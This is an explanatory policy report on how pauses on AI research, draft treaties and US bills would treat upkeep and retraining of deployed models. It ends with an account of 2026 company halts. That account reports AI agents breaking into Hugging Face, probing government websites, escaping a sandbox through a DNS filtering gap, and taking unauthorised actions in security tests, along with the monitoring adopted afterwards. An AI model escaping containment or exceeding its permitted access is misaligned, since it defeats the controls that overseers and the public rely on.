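# Serving, patching and fine-tuning deployed AI models during a pause on AI research

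## What a research pause would stop and what deployed models need

A research pause is a binding halt to work that makes AI systems more capable. Most of the worry behind the idea is about AI-driven research, meaning AI research in which AI systems do most of the designing, coding and running of experiments. A model that can do this research helps build a better model, which then does the research faster. In the extreme case, usually called recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their own successors with little human input.

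When a pause began, companies would already be running models for customers and the public. These models need servers, repairs and defences against attackers, and many businesses adapt them for their own use. Anyone drafting a pause has to decide how much of this work to permit. A maintenance exemption would let upkeep of existing models continue, but developers could also use it to carry on the capability work that the pause was meant to end.

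No mandatory pause on AI research exists as of December 2026, but two companies have voluntarily delayed training. OpenAI halted frontier training for a time in August (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*), and Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and offers an early outline of legislation for slowing down instead. A day later, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland still urged a pause on AI research as soon as possible. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has written much of the recent work on slowing AI down.

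### How a model is made and used

A large AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights in stages.

Pre-training comes first and is usually the largest stage. The model predicts each next piece of a very large general dataset, much of it text, and after every prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (arithmetic operations). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They also estimate that sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 together in 2025, need about two years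 to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3 on those chips would have taken roughly six years.

Post-training is any training a model receives after pre-training. It turns a system that continues text into one that follows instructions, writes working code or declines a dangerous request. One form is fine-tuning, which uses a smaller dataset or a single task. Either the developer or a customer can do it. For example, an insurer might fine-tune a model on its own claims letters. In reinforcement learning, another form, the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

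After training, people use a model through inference, which means running it to produce output without changing its weights. A chatbot produces every reply this way. Serving means running inference for users, including the servers and software it requires.

A deployed model's scaffolding includes its prompts, tools such as a web browser, memory, and agent programs that let it work through a long job step by step. New scaffolding leaves the weights alone, but with a browser and a notebook the same model may finish a job that it would fail in a bare chat window. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, and they leave prompting out of their list of controlled methods because it does not change them. That distinction is easy to state, but drafters also need to consider capability gains, meaning measurable rises in what a model can do.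 These can come from new scaffolding as well as from parameter changes, whatever the developer calls the change.

### Four different freezes

People use the word "pause" for four measures that stop quite different things.

A training freeze stops new training runs, or runs above a certain size. Staff and AI systems can keep looking for better methods and apply them when the freeze lifts, so a short freeze may achieve little. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland estimates that a six-week delay to one pre-training run, with research continuing, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the model somewhat understates the delay, and such forecasts rest on many assumptions about how research speeds up, but the delay could be much longer than three days and still fall far short of six weeks. A cap on pre-training alone also lets developers advance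 through post-training and scaffolding. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, listed this among the weaknesses of such a limit in a proposal that Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examined in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

A research pause is a research freeze, which stops the search for better methods. Most proposals combine it with a training freeze. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that wants governments to prevent superintelligence for now, dislike restricting research but argue that a limit on training cannot hold without it. They cite estimates that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit after two years would match one nine times larger at the start. A single invention can reduce the FLOP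 needed by more than a year of typical progress does. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold.

A release freeze keeps new models off the market but doesn't stop companies from using them internally. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced a model named Mythos but declined to release it publicly, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, 2026). Anthropic's own researchers were already using it. In a March poll of 130 of them, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI at all (Anthropic, *When AI builds itself*, 2026). Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower, but a release freeze would not have prevented the speed-up.

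The last measure is a freeze on running existing models, which would cut off their users. It is nearly the opposite of a research freeze. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) describes how serving could continue while frontier capabilities more or less stood still, if governments required companies to use their computing power only for outside customers and leave any remainder idle. However, an AI system does research by running, so AI-driven research consists largely of inference. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments have to control inference as well as training, and that this would take more invasive measures than those they propose.

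Much of the recent writing discusses "pacing" instead of pausing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) uses the term for any intervention that delays the arrival of AI at a given level of capability. A pause is the most extreme form of pacing.

### Who does the research, and what it is about

A pause has to specify both who may not do the research and which research they may not do. Neither is simple.

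People and AI systems already share the work inside the leading companies. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, while people still chose most of the problems. In one experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing, although the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. People had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. This would count as AI-driven research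 under a rule based on who ran the experiments, but not under one based on who set the goal.

In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes a spectrum of ways to use AI in AI development. At one end, companies use models to write data-filtering code and speed up calculations on their chips, as they have for years. At the other, a model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei wants a legal line somewhere in between.

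Wherever that line fell, a ban on AI-driven research alone would leave human engineers free to improve models. Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before the company released its coding agent in February 2025. Yet in about the year before that release, Anthropic's models went from completing software tasks that take a person four minutes to completing ones that take an hour and a half. Without AI help, engineers would work more slowly, but they would not stop. They are few enough to watch, since Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. AI systems are far easier to copy than people and harder to detect, though monitoring them raises fewer legal and moral objections.

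A pause rule based on who does the work can also prohibit maintenance. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors in Anthropic's customer interface a thousand times rarer. The supervising engineer thought the job would have taken a person four years. A pause that barred AI systems from all technical work on models would have stopped these fixes.

So the subject of the research matters too, and somebody has to define it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that slows progress when governments restrict what it covers, that holds up when companies relabel their work, and on which reasonable experts mostly agree. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three criteria, but they reject this definition because it would leave companies unable to spend anything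 on safety research and would restrict outside access to models, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. They settle for a narrower definition that errs towards counting harmless work as capability work.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how a company might report its use of computing power: 64% on capability research, 19% on serving customers, 4% on classifiers that screen for misuse, 4% on other research, and some of it idle. The paper's plan would cut capability research to about 20% and raise serving to 51%. The Institute for Progress (IFP) would likewise move resources from risky automated research to inference and new applications. But new applications usually involve scaffolding and often fine-tuning, both of which can increase a model's capabilities.

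Limits on what is researched can be combined with limits on who does the research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare a cap on the share of computing that goes to capability research with a rule that bars companies from using their newest or strongest models as researchers. They slightly and tentatively prefer the cap, and would use both if politics allowed.

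### The everyday work behind a deployed model

A company that serves a deployed model has to keep maintaining the service, because demand changes, chips wear out, attackers find new tricks and customers report faults. This work falls into seven kinds, only some of which change the model's weights.

| Activity | What it involves | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Adding servers, or moving them between products, as demand rises and falls | No |
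| Hardware changes | Moving the model to other chips and adapting the software | Not through training, though rounding the numbers to suit a chip alters them slightly |
| Security patches | Closing a weakness that an attacker could use | Sometimes |
| Bug fixes | Making the system do what its makers already intended | Sometimes |
| Safeguard updates | Revising misuse filters and refusals as people find ways round them | Sometimes |
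| Version updates | Replacing the model behind a product with a revised one | Usually |
| Customer fine-tuning | Adapting the model to one business's data or task | Yes, or it adds a small extra set of weights |

Even a rich company can run short of computing capacity. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan so that existing ones would have enough (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A pause that froze the number of servers along with the research would make such shortages routine. Security patches are also becoming more urgent. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in widely used software within weeks, and that defenders now have more trouble patching flaws than finding them. The software that serves AI models can be searched for vulnerabilities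 in the same way.

Most of a drafter's difficulties come from the activities in the table's "sometimes" rows. A company can often stop a misuse either by adding a filter outside the model or by training the model to refuse. Both are safeguard updates, but only the second is a training run.

### When a repair is also an improvement

Suppose a deployed coding agent often fails partway through long jobs because one in every hundred of its tool commands is in the wrong format, which ends the job. After customers complain, the developer collects the failed commands and uses a little reinforcement learning to reward correct formatting. Only one command in a thousand then fails.

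By any ordinary standard this is a bug fix, since the makers always intended the agent to format its commands properly. But if a job needs 500 commands and failures are independent, the fix raises the agent's chance of finishing it from 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is less than 1%, to 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. A test of how long a task the agent can complete, a common measure of AI progress, would show a large capability gain. If some of those long jobs are machine-learning experiments, the repaired agent is also a better AI researcher.

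The company may not have disguised anything. The same change to the weights produced both the repair and the gain in capability, so a regulator cannot approve one and forbid the other. The case is not unusual. Anthropic describes most progress in AI as incremental: "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again."

Little research addresses where upkeep ends and capability work begins. Scher writes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep serving existing models under an international halt, but treats the choice of which research to restrict as out of scope. An earlier paper from the same institute, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), considers halting deployment as well as development and describes its ideas as "relatively nascent". Westover and Sheffield come closest to addressing the question, but they say the boundaries are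 too fuzzy for any definition to track what really improves capabilities.

They also treat work that needs little computing as negligible, which would include the formatting fix. This makes upkeep easier but may be too lenient. According to an analysis Scher cites, about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips' worth of computing to develop. Many ideas that work at that scale fail in larger tests, as Scher also points out, so a ban on large experiments would still slow research. But it would not stop a developer from gradually improving a model already in use through small repairs.

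## What draft agreements and bills would allow

The most complete draft treaty for pausing AI research would allow small repairs and restrict large ones. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, with notes on each, and is written for a coalition led by the United States and China. They offer it as an illustration and call its numbers guesses that need more study. Governments have not adopted it. The bills before the US Congress are closer to becoming law, but none would order a general halt to research, and their effect on maintenance has to be inferred from rules written for other purposes.

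### Running models and replacing chips

The MIRI draft would let companies keep serving their existing models, since it bans certain kinds of training but not inference. In the notes, Scher and colleagues accept that there are "legitimate reasons" to keep running services such as current versions of ChatGPT.

This permission comes with conditions. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be in a facility that the government had declared to the coalition's technical body. That body would employ experts and coordinate inspections. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would show what the chips were doing. If these methods could not rule out prohibited work, the operator would have to switch the chips off, even if customers depended on them.

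The technical body could also limit the speed of the links between chips. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so a cluster with slow cables can serve a model but can hardly train one. Slower links would make inspection easier, but they would also make deployed models harder to maintain, because a company would probably need a separate set of well-connected chips to run even a small, legal fine-tuning job.

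Under the draft, the coalition's executive council could cap yearly production of AI chips at a level that allowed "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications". This is the closest the draft comes to a maintenance exemption, and it covers only hardware. Other rules would slow routine repairs. Governments would have to give fourteen days' notice before anyone moved AI chips and then wait for approval, although they could report emergency moves afterwards. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage its parts without permission.

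The draft also restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips. Replacement chips would therefore be similar to the old ones, and a service with a growing number of users could not rely on better hardware to keep up.

### How much retraining the draft permits

The draft's definition of a training run covers fine-tuning, such as training an existing chatbot on an insurer's letters, as well as building a new model. The draft also treats any training of a model created before the agreement as post-training. Otherwise, a company could resume pre-training an old model under the higher limit for new models.

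The draft would ban post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. Companies could do runs below 10²² FLOP, about a week's work for sixteen H100s, without getting permission or reporting them. For training new models, the ban would start above 10²⁴ FLOP, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval.

The ceiling is lower for old models because many powerful ones already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had released the weights of many of them, so governments could not stop people from running them but could prevent large modifications.

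These limits depend on how much computing a change takes, not on what it does. Retraining the coding agent to format its commands correctly would probably take well under 10²² FLOP, so its developer could do it without telling anyone, despite the large capability gain. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they limit computing instead because nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it. That reason is weaker for an update, since the developer already has the old version and can test both.

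The draft also treats each run separately, with no clause that adds up successive runs on the same model. A developer could retrain a model every week with slightly less than 10²² FLOP and never ask permission, and within three months the total would pass the 10²³ at which a single run becomes illegal. Inspectors at a declared facility might notice the pattern. The draft restricts research into training methods designed to evade the limits, and the technical body could perhaps interpret this to cover deliberate splitting. But a company that retrains weekly to fix faults its customers report isn't trying to evade the limits, and its model may improve just as much as one whose developer splits runs deliberately.

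A developer could also get around the lower limit on retraining an old model by training a smaller new one on the old model's answers, using up to 10²⁴ FLOP if inspectors approved. The new model might then replace the old one in the same product, under the same name.

The training limits in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement do not cover prompts, tools and other scaffolding. They recognise in their notes that someone might discover a way of prompting that makes an old model perform much better, but their remedy is weak. The technical body could require tests of models that developers trained or post-trained under the agreement, but not of an older model given new scaffolding without retraining. The draft's response to worrying results is to tighten limits such as those on training, clusters and research, but lowering the training limit would not undo the gains from a better prompt.

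### Approval, carve-outs and who can change the rules

A developer that wanted to use more than 10²² FLOP to retrain a model would have to submit its training code, its training data and an estimate of the computing it would use. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors could refuse or demand changes. They would also check that the code used only techniques on the technical body's whitelist. The body could agree in advance to small changes during the run, ask for copies of the model, and order a pause if the model showed worrying capabilities.

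The November draft sets no deadline for the inspectors to answer. *Article IV* of an earlier version of the treaty, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has the same FLOP limits but no whitelist. It lets a run go ahead if the international authority has not replied within 30 days. The authority could extend that period repeatedly, though governments could appeal against excessive delays.

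Even 30 days is a long time for some kinds of upkeep. Suppose users discover a prompt that makes a deployed model give instructions for a dangerous attack. Under either version, the company could put a filter in front of the model the same day. But it would have to wait for approval to retrain the model to refuse if the job needed more than 10²² FLOP. The approval rule favours filters and small retraining jobs over larger, more thorough ones, whether or not the quicker measures work as well.

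The draft might help, since it would let the technical body exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considered safe. An exempt run could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, and one between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could be presumed approved. The list does not include security patches, bug fixes or maintenance in general, so these could qualify only as other safe activities, and a company would not know in advance whether they did. The earlier version has almost the same list but requires a two-thirds vote of the executive council for each exemption.

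If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general could immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The clause does not require emergency changes to tighten the rules, so the director-general could presumably raise a limit for a month to let companies fix a dangerous flaw.

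At first, the executive council's only members would be the United States and China. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council could ignore their advice. In practice, the two countries would decide how much upkeep companies everywhere could do on deployed models.

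### An engineer who makes serving faster

Finding a way to serve the same model with half as many chips could count as either maintenance or restricted research, depending on which version of the treaty applies. Customers would notice only faster, cheaper replies.

The earlier version is broader. *Article VIII* on If Anyone Builds It restricts improvements to frontier methods that would raise capabilities or improve "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". Serving a model is deployment and use, so this phrase seems to cover the engineer. However, it applies only to methods for creating frontier models, and *Article II* on If Anyone Builds It excludes methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged. Much depends on how the engineer achieved the saving:

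- A better way of grouping users' requests, so that the chips process many at once, leaves the parameters alone. It falls outside the restriction.
- A better way of rounding the weights, so that they take up less memory, changes the parameters and makes the model cheaper to use. Read literally, the restriction covers it, even though the engineer has trained nothing.
- A better way of splitting a model across many chips is harder to classify. The definition lists "parallelism strategies" among frontier methods, but splitting a finished model for serving need not change its parameters.

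The November draft replaces this clause with a narrower one, which restricts new methods for training general-purpose systems only if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing needed to develop such systems. Halving the cost of serving does neither, so all three improvements appear to be legal. The draft also permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, if it does not advance general abilities.

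The notes to the same article are less permissive. In them, Scher and colleagues write that a research ban would have to cover advances in the algorithms used for inference as well as for pre-training and post-training. The notes therefore give an engineer reason to ask before doing work that the article alone seems to allow.

Caution about more efficient inference is justified because AI systems do research by running. A company that halves the computing needed for inference can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Some models also give better answers when they use more computing on each one, and this saving lets a company offer that to more users. An engineer who only wants to cut the electricity bill may therefore also speed up research and improve the product.

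Under the draft, a research-controls division would settle such cases. It would answer questions about what counts as restricted research and divide that research into prohibited work and controlled work, which could continue under monitoring. It could also place American and Chinese auditors inside former AI research organisations and in projects that are difficult to distinguish from restricted research. A company such as OpenAI that kept its engineers to maintain old models would fit both descriptions. Serving improvements might fit the controlled category, but Scher and colleagues do not assign them to either one.

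### Whether limits on computing are enough

A common criticism of FLOP limits is that they don't restrict progress in algorithms and data. A developer limited to 10²³ FLOP can still get more from each operation by choosing better training examples or inventing a better training method. Scher and colleagues accept this criticism, so their draft restricts research as well as training.

They argue that if algorithms kept improving at their usual pace, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which they doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable. They worry more about sudden advances, which could come with little warning. They are particularly concerned about inventions that make much better use of inference or fine-tuning, the two activities that a permissive approach to upkeep would restrict least. Approaches other than deep learning, the basis of today's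 models, might also need so little computing that limits on chips would be useless.

Some of the draft's other provisions serve as a second defence. The computing limit for new models is slightly below the amount used for models near the frontier in August 2025, which leaves a margin for better algorithms. Supervised runs would show the technical body how capable models of a given size had become. Inspectors who found an unfamiliar method in a company's training code would also have evidence of forbidden research.

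This answer covers algorithms better than data. A new technique for selecting training examples might count as an improved method, but collecting more good examples for an approved technique does not seem to. Everyday service constantly produces such examples, since each failed job or complaint shows a developer what to correct. Inspectors would see the data for runs above 10²² FLOP, and Scher and colleagues suggest checking whether it trains a model for dangerous tasks such as automating AI research. Smaller runs would escape this check, so a developer could use old methods and little computing to steadily improve a released model from its users' complaints without breaking any rule in the draft.

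The draft also relies on a judgement from August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much through inference alone. Scher and colleagues warned that monitoring would become harder the longer companies kept improving their models. Since then, Claude has come to write most of Anthropic's merged code, so permission to run existing models now gives access to much more research ability than it did when they wrote the draft.

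### Amodei's waiting period

Under Amodei's November 2026 plan, a company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The plan also calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. The waiting period resembles a rule against using a company's newest or strongest models as researchers, which elifland and romeo compared with a cap on research computing.

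A wait of this kind would hardly affect the upkeep of models already on sale. Companies could continue to serve them, and older AI systems could continue to fix them. Updates are harder to regulate because the wait applies only if the model is "much stronger". A developer that would have to wait after one large improvement might never have to if it reached the same level through ten modest updates, unless the law compared each version with the one from several months before.

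Legislators would also have to define what counts as building the next model. Many updates start from the previous version's weights, so a company could describe the same retraining job as a repair to the old model or the first stage of a new one. A newly built model could do the job immediately if it were described as a repair, but would otherwise have to wait.

### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in when the government could step in, so they might also differ in how they treat a change to a model already in use.

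Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Jacobs's office announced the outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That authority could presumably apply to models already released. The announcement does not discuss model updates.

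The discussion draft has the provision closest to a research pause. According to Hashim and colleagues, the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months. A limit on growth might apply to an update whatever its developer called it, since it concerns capability rather than the size of the training run. The formatting repair could then count as capability growth even though MIRI's limits would not cover it. Much would depend on how officials measured growth, and whether they compared successive versions of one product or only new models.

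The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would give companies a financial reason to keep correcting released models, so a strict limit on growth could conflict with the liability rule.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which companies need approval before they release an advanced model. Its effect on upkeep would depend largely on which changes make a released model count as a new one. If every revised version needed a licence, a bug fix could wait for approval alongside a new flagship model, but if none did, a company could get a modest model approved and then strengthen it. A workable licence would need to allow some changes and require new approval for others.

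Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the **FRONTIER Act** with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) covers updates in some detail.

The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling for retraining. Training above that threshold would be legal, but the law would apply to the model. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer, so successive updates add up, unlike in the MIRI draft. A model released at 9 × 10²⁵ operations would become a frontier model once updates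 had added more than 10²⁵. Customers' fine-tuning seems not to count, because the bill refers to changes that the developer applies. But if a customer supplies the data and the developer runs the training, the bill could be read either way.

Large developers would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year. A developer would count as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. That spending includes fine-tuning, modification and security, so spending on upkeep could help bring a company under these duties.

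A developer would also have to disclose substantial modifications, which the bill defines as significant changes in how a frontier model is deployed that call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are offering a new way to fine-tune the model, releasing weights and adding a feature. This definition is wider than MIRI's in one way, because a browser tool or a longer memory could qualify without any change to the weights. It may be narrower in another, because a developer could retrain a model to be much better at programming while offering it to the same customers in the same way.

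The bill does not seem to use the term "substantial modification" consistently. In the rule for counting operations, it covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office likewise describes the 10²⁶ total as the original run plus any later substantial modification, so at least this summary uses the term for retraining. The bill would give an under secretary of commerce 180 days to write criteria for the term. Developers would also have to publish their own process for deciding whether a change qualified, so they would be the first to judge ordinary updates.

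The under secretary could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, and no change could take effect for at least 180 days. Under the MIRI draft, the director-general could lower a limit overnight. If developers keep needing less computing to reach a given capability, a growing number of capable models will fall below a threshold that can't be lowered. Counting the computing used for updates would only partly offset this, because a small but effective retraining run adds little to the total.

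None of these duties would stop a developer from serving or repairing a model as part of normal business. The government would have a separate power to intervene, which a commentary in Policy Gradients describes as covering both the development and deployment of a model. An order against deployment could cut off a model's users, which the MIRI draft is generally written to avoid.

### The texts side by side

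The table compares how the six proposals would treat four kinds of maintenance. Many entries are inferences from the wording, because few of the proposals have rules written for maintenance.

| Proposal | Running an existing model | Making serving faster | Adding prompts or tools | Retraining a released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, November 2025 | Allowed in monitored facilities | Apparently allowed, though the notes cast doubt on it | Allowed | Free up to 10²² FLOP, approval up to 10²³, banned above |
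| Earlier online version | No ban in its training article | Restricted if a new method changes the weights | Outside the restricted methods | Same limits, but 30 days without a reply counts as approval |
| Amodei's plan | Outside the waiting period | Outside the waiting period | A wait before research use if the model becomes much stronger | A wait before research use if the model becomes much stronger |
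| SAFE AI Act draft | Allowed unless the government uses its power to stop a model | Probably unaffected if capabilities stay the same | Possible limits on capability growth | Possible limits on capability growth |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Probably no new approval | Depends on what counts as a new release | Depends on what counts as a new release |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Allowed unless the government suspends the model | Probably no disclosure | Disclosure if a new feature calls for a risk assessment | Allowed; counts towards 10²⁶ operations, with disclosure of substantial modifications |

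## What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped and kept running in 2026

No law defined a pause in 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their own work and had to decide what the halt covered. Both kept released models running during these halts. In June, by contrast, a US government directive led Anthropic to take released models offline while its research continued.

| When | Company | What stopped | What continued |
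|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic, on a government directive | Released models | Research |
| Summer | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models; some inference for research | Smaller training runs, public products |
| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks; some security tests; new product features | Other training, public products |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | One training run at first; from about 25 September, all training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | ChatGPT and access for business customers |
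| November to at least January | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | Current models, other research |

### OpenAI's summer halt

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 7 August, the company concluded that its then-unreleased model Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's risk framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*.

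On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. The largest reinforcement learning run that OpenAI had planned was still on hold. The disclosure gave no start date for the two-week pause, but Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) places it in July.

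OpenAI had also restricted inference immediately after the break-in, when it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers soon restored a more limited way to execute code and then reviewed the workloads one by one. In mid-August, many workloads involving Astra were still waiting for more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to those systems first, which implies that the halt had interrupted some of it.

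Before starting the largest run, OpenAI wanted evidence that its models behaved well, so it continued smaller training runs and tests. A mandatory pause that ended only when developers produced such evidence would also have to permit some training.

New software now monitors frontier models as they work and alerts staff, who should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing as the inference it covers, and Deutscher suggests that OpenAI might eventually have to raise prices to pay for it.

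### Why the September pause covered inference

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run was doing a search task on a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web addresses into network locations, and used it to reach a public chatbot. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (2026) reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned the run and planned a new one with more alignment training, although the old run had already penalised such escapes.

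On 25 September OpenAI announced a wider halt, pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites during the summer. Condon connects the pause with those incidents, while OpenAI itself attributes it to the DNS gap.

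The company included inference because an agent running with tools can escape whether it is being trained, being evaluated or helping a researcher, even if its weights don't change. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, so pausing only training would not have prevented it. OpenAI's safety argument had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, an assumption that could fail for any tool-using model behind the same filter. Inference without tools stayed outside the pause, presumably because a model that only returns text has far fewer ways to escape.

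OpenAI therefore decided what to stop based on how capable a model was and whether it had tools. That makes sense for containing agents, but it would leave gaps in a pause on AI research. Older models could still write code for experiments, and staff could still ask the strongest models for ideas in a plain chat window.

北京商报 reports that the pause applied only to internal research and did not affect ChatGPT or the API, the service that lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their software. The company's phrase alone does not make this distinction, since a released model that browses the web is also doing inference with tools. A law that copied the phrase without exempting service to customers could shut down many ordinary AI products.

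Before resuming, OpenAI had to confirm that the gap was closed and have its testers attack the system again. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. By then the company had tightened its security and barred internet access during frontier training. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the top models also resumed. If the wider halt began on the day OpenAI announced it, it lasted six days.

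### Anthropic's product engineers

Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic still maintained that its safeguards were good enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had also stopped some work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes three incidents in which models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. In one, a misconfigured test environment at an outside evaluator gave the model internet access.

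Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests too. For several weeks it also stopped training unreleased models in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings where a model practises tasks) so it could install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around the models. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September, but some environments remained closed until staff had reviewed them or updated the monitoring.

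The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. Of all the halts in 2026, this came closest to limiting a deployed product to maintenance. It was almost the reverse of a research pause with a maintenance exemption, because the company stopped feature work on customers' products but mostly kept training unreleased models.

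### A delay to pre-training

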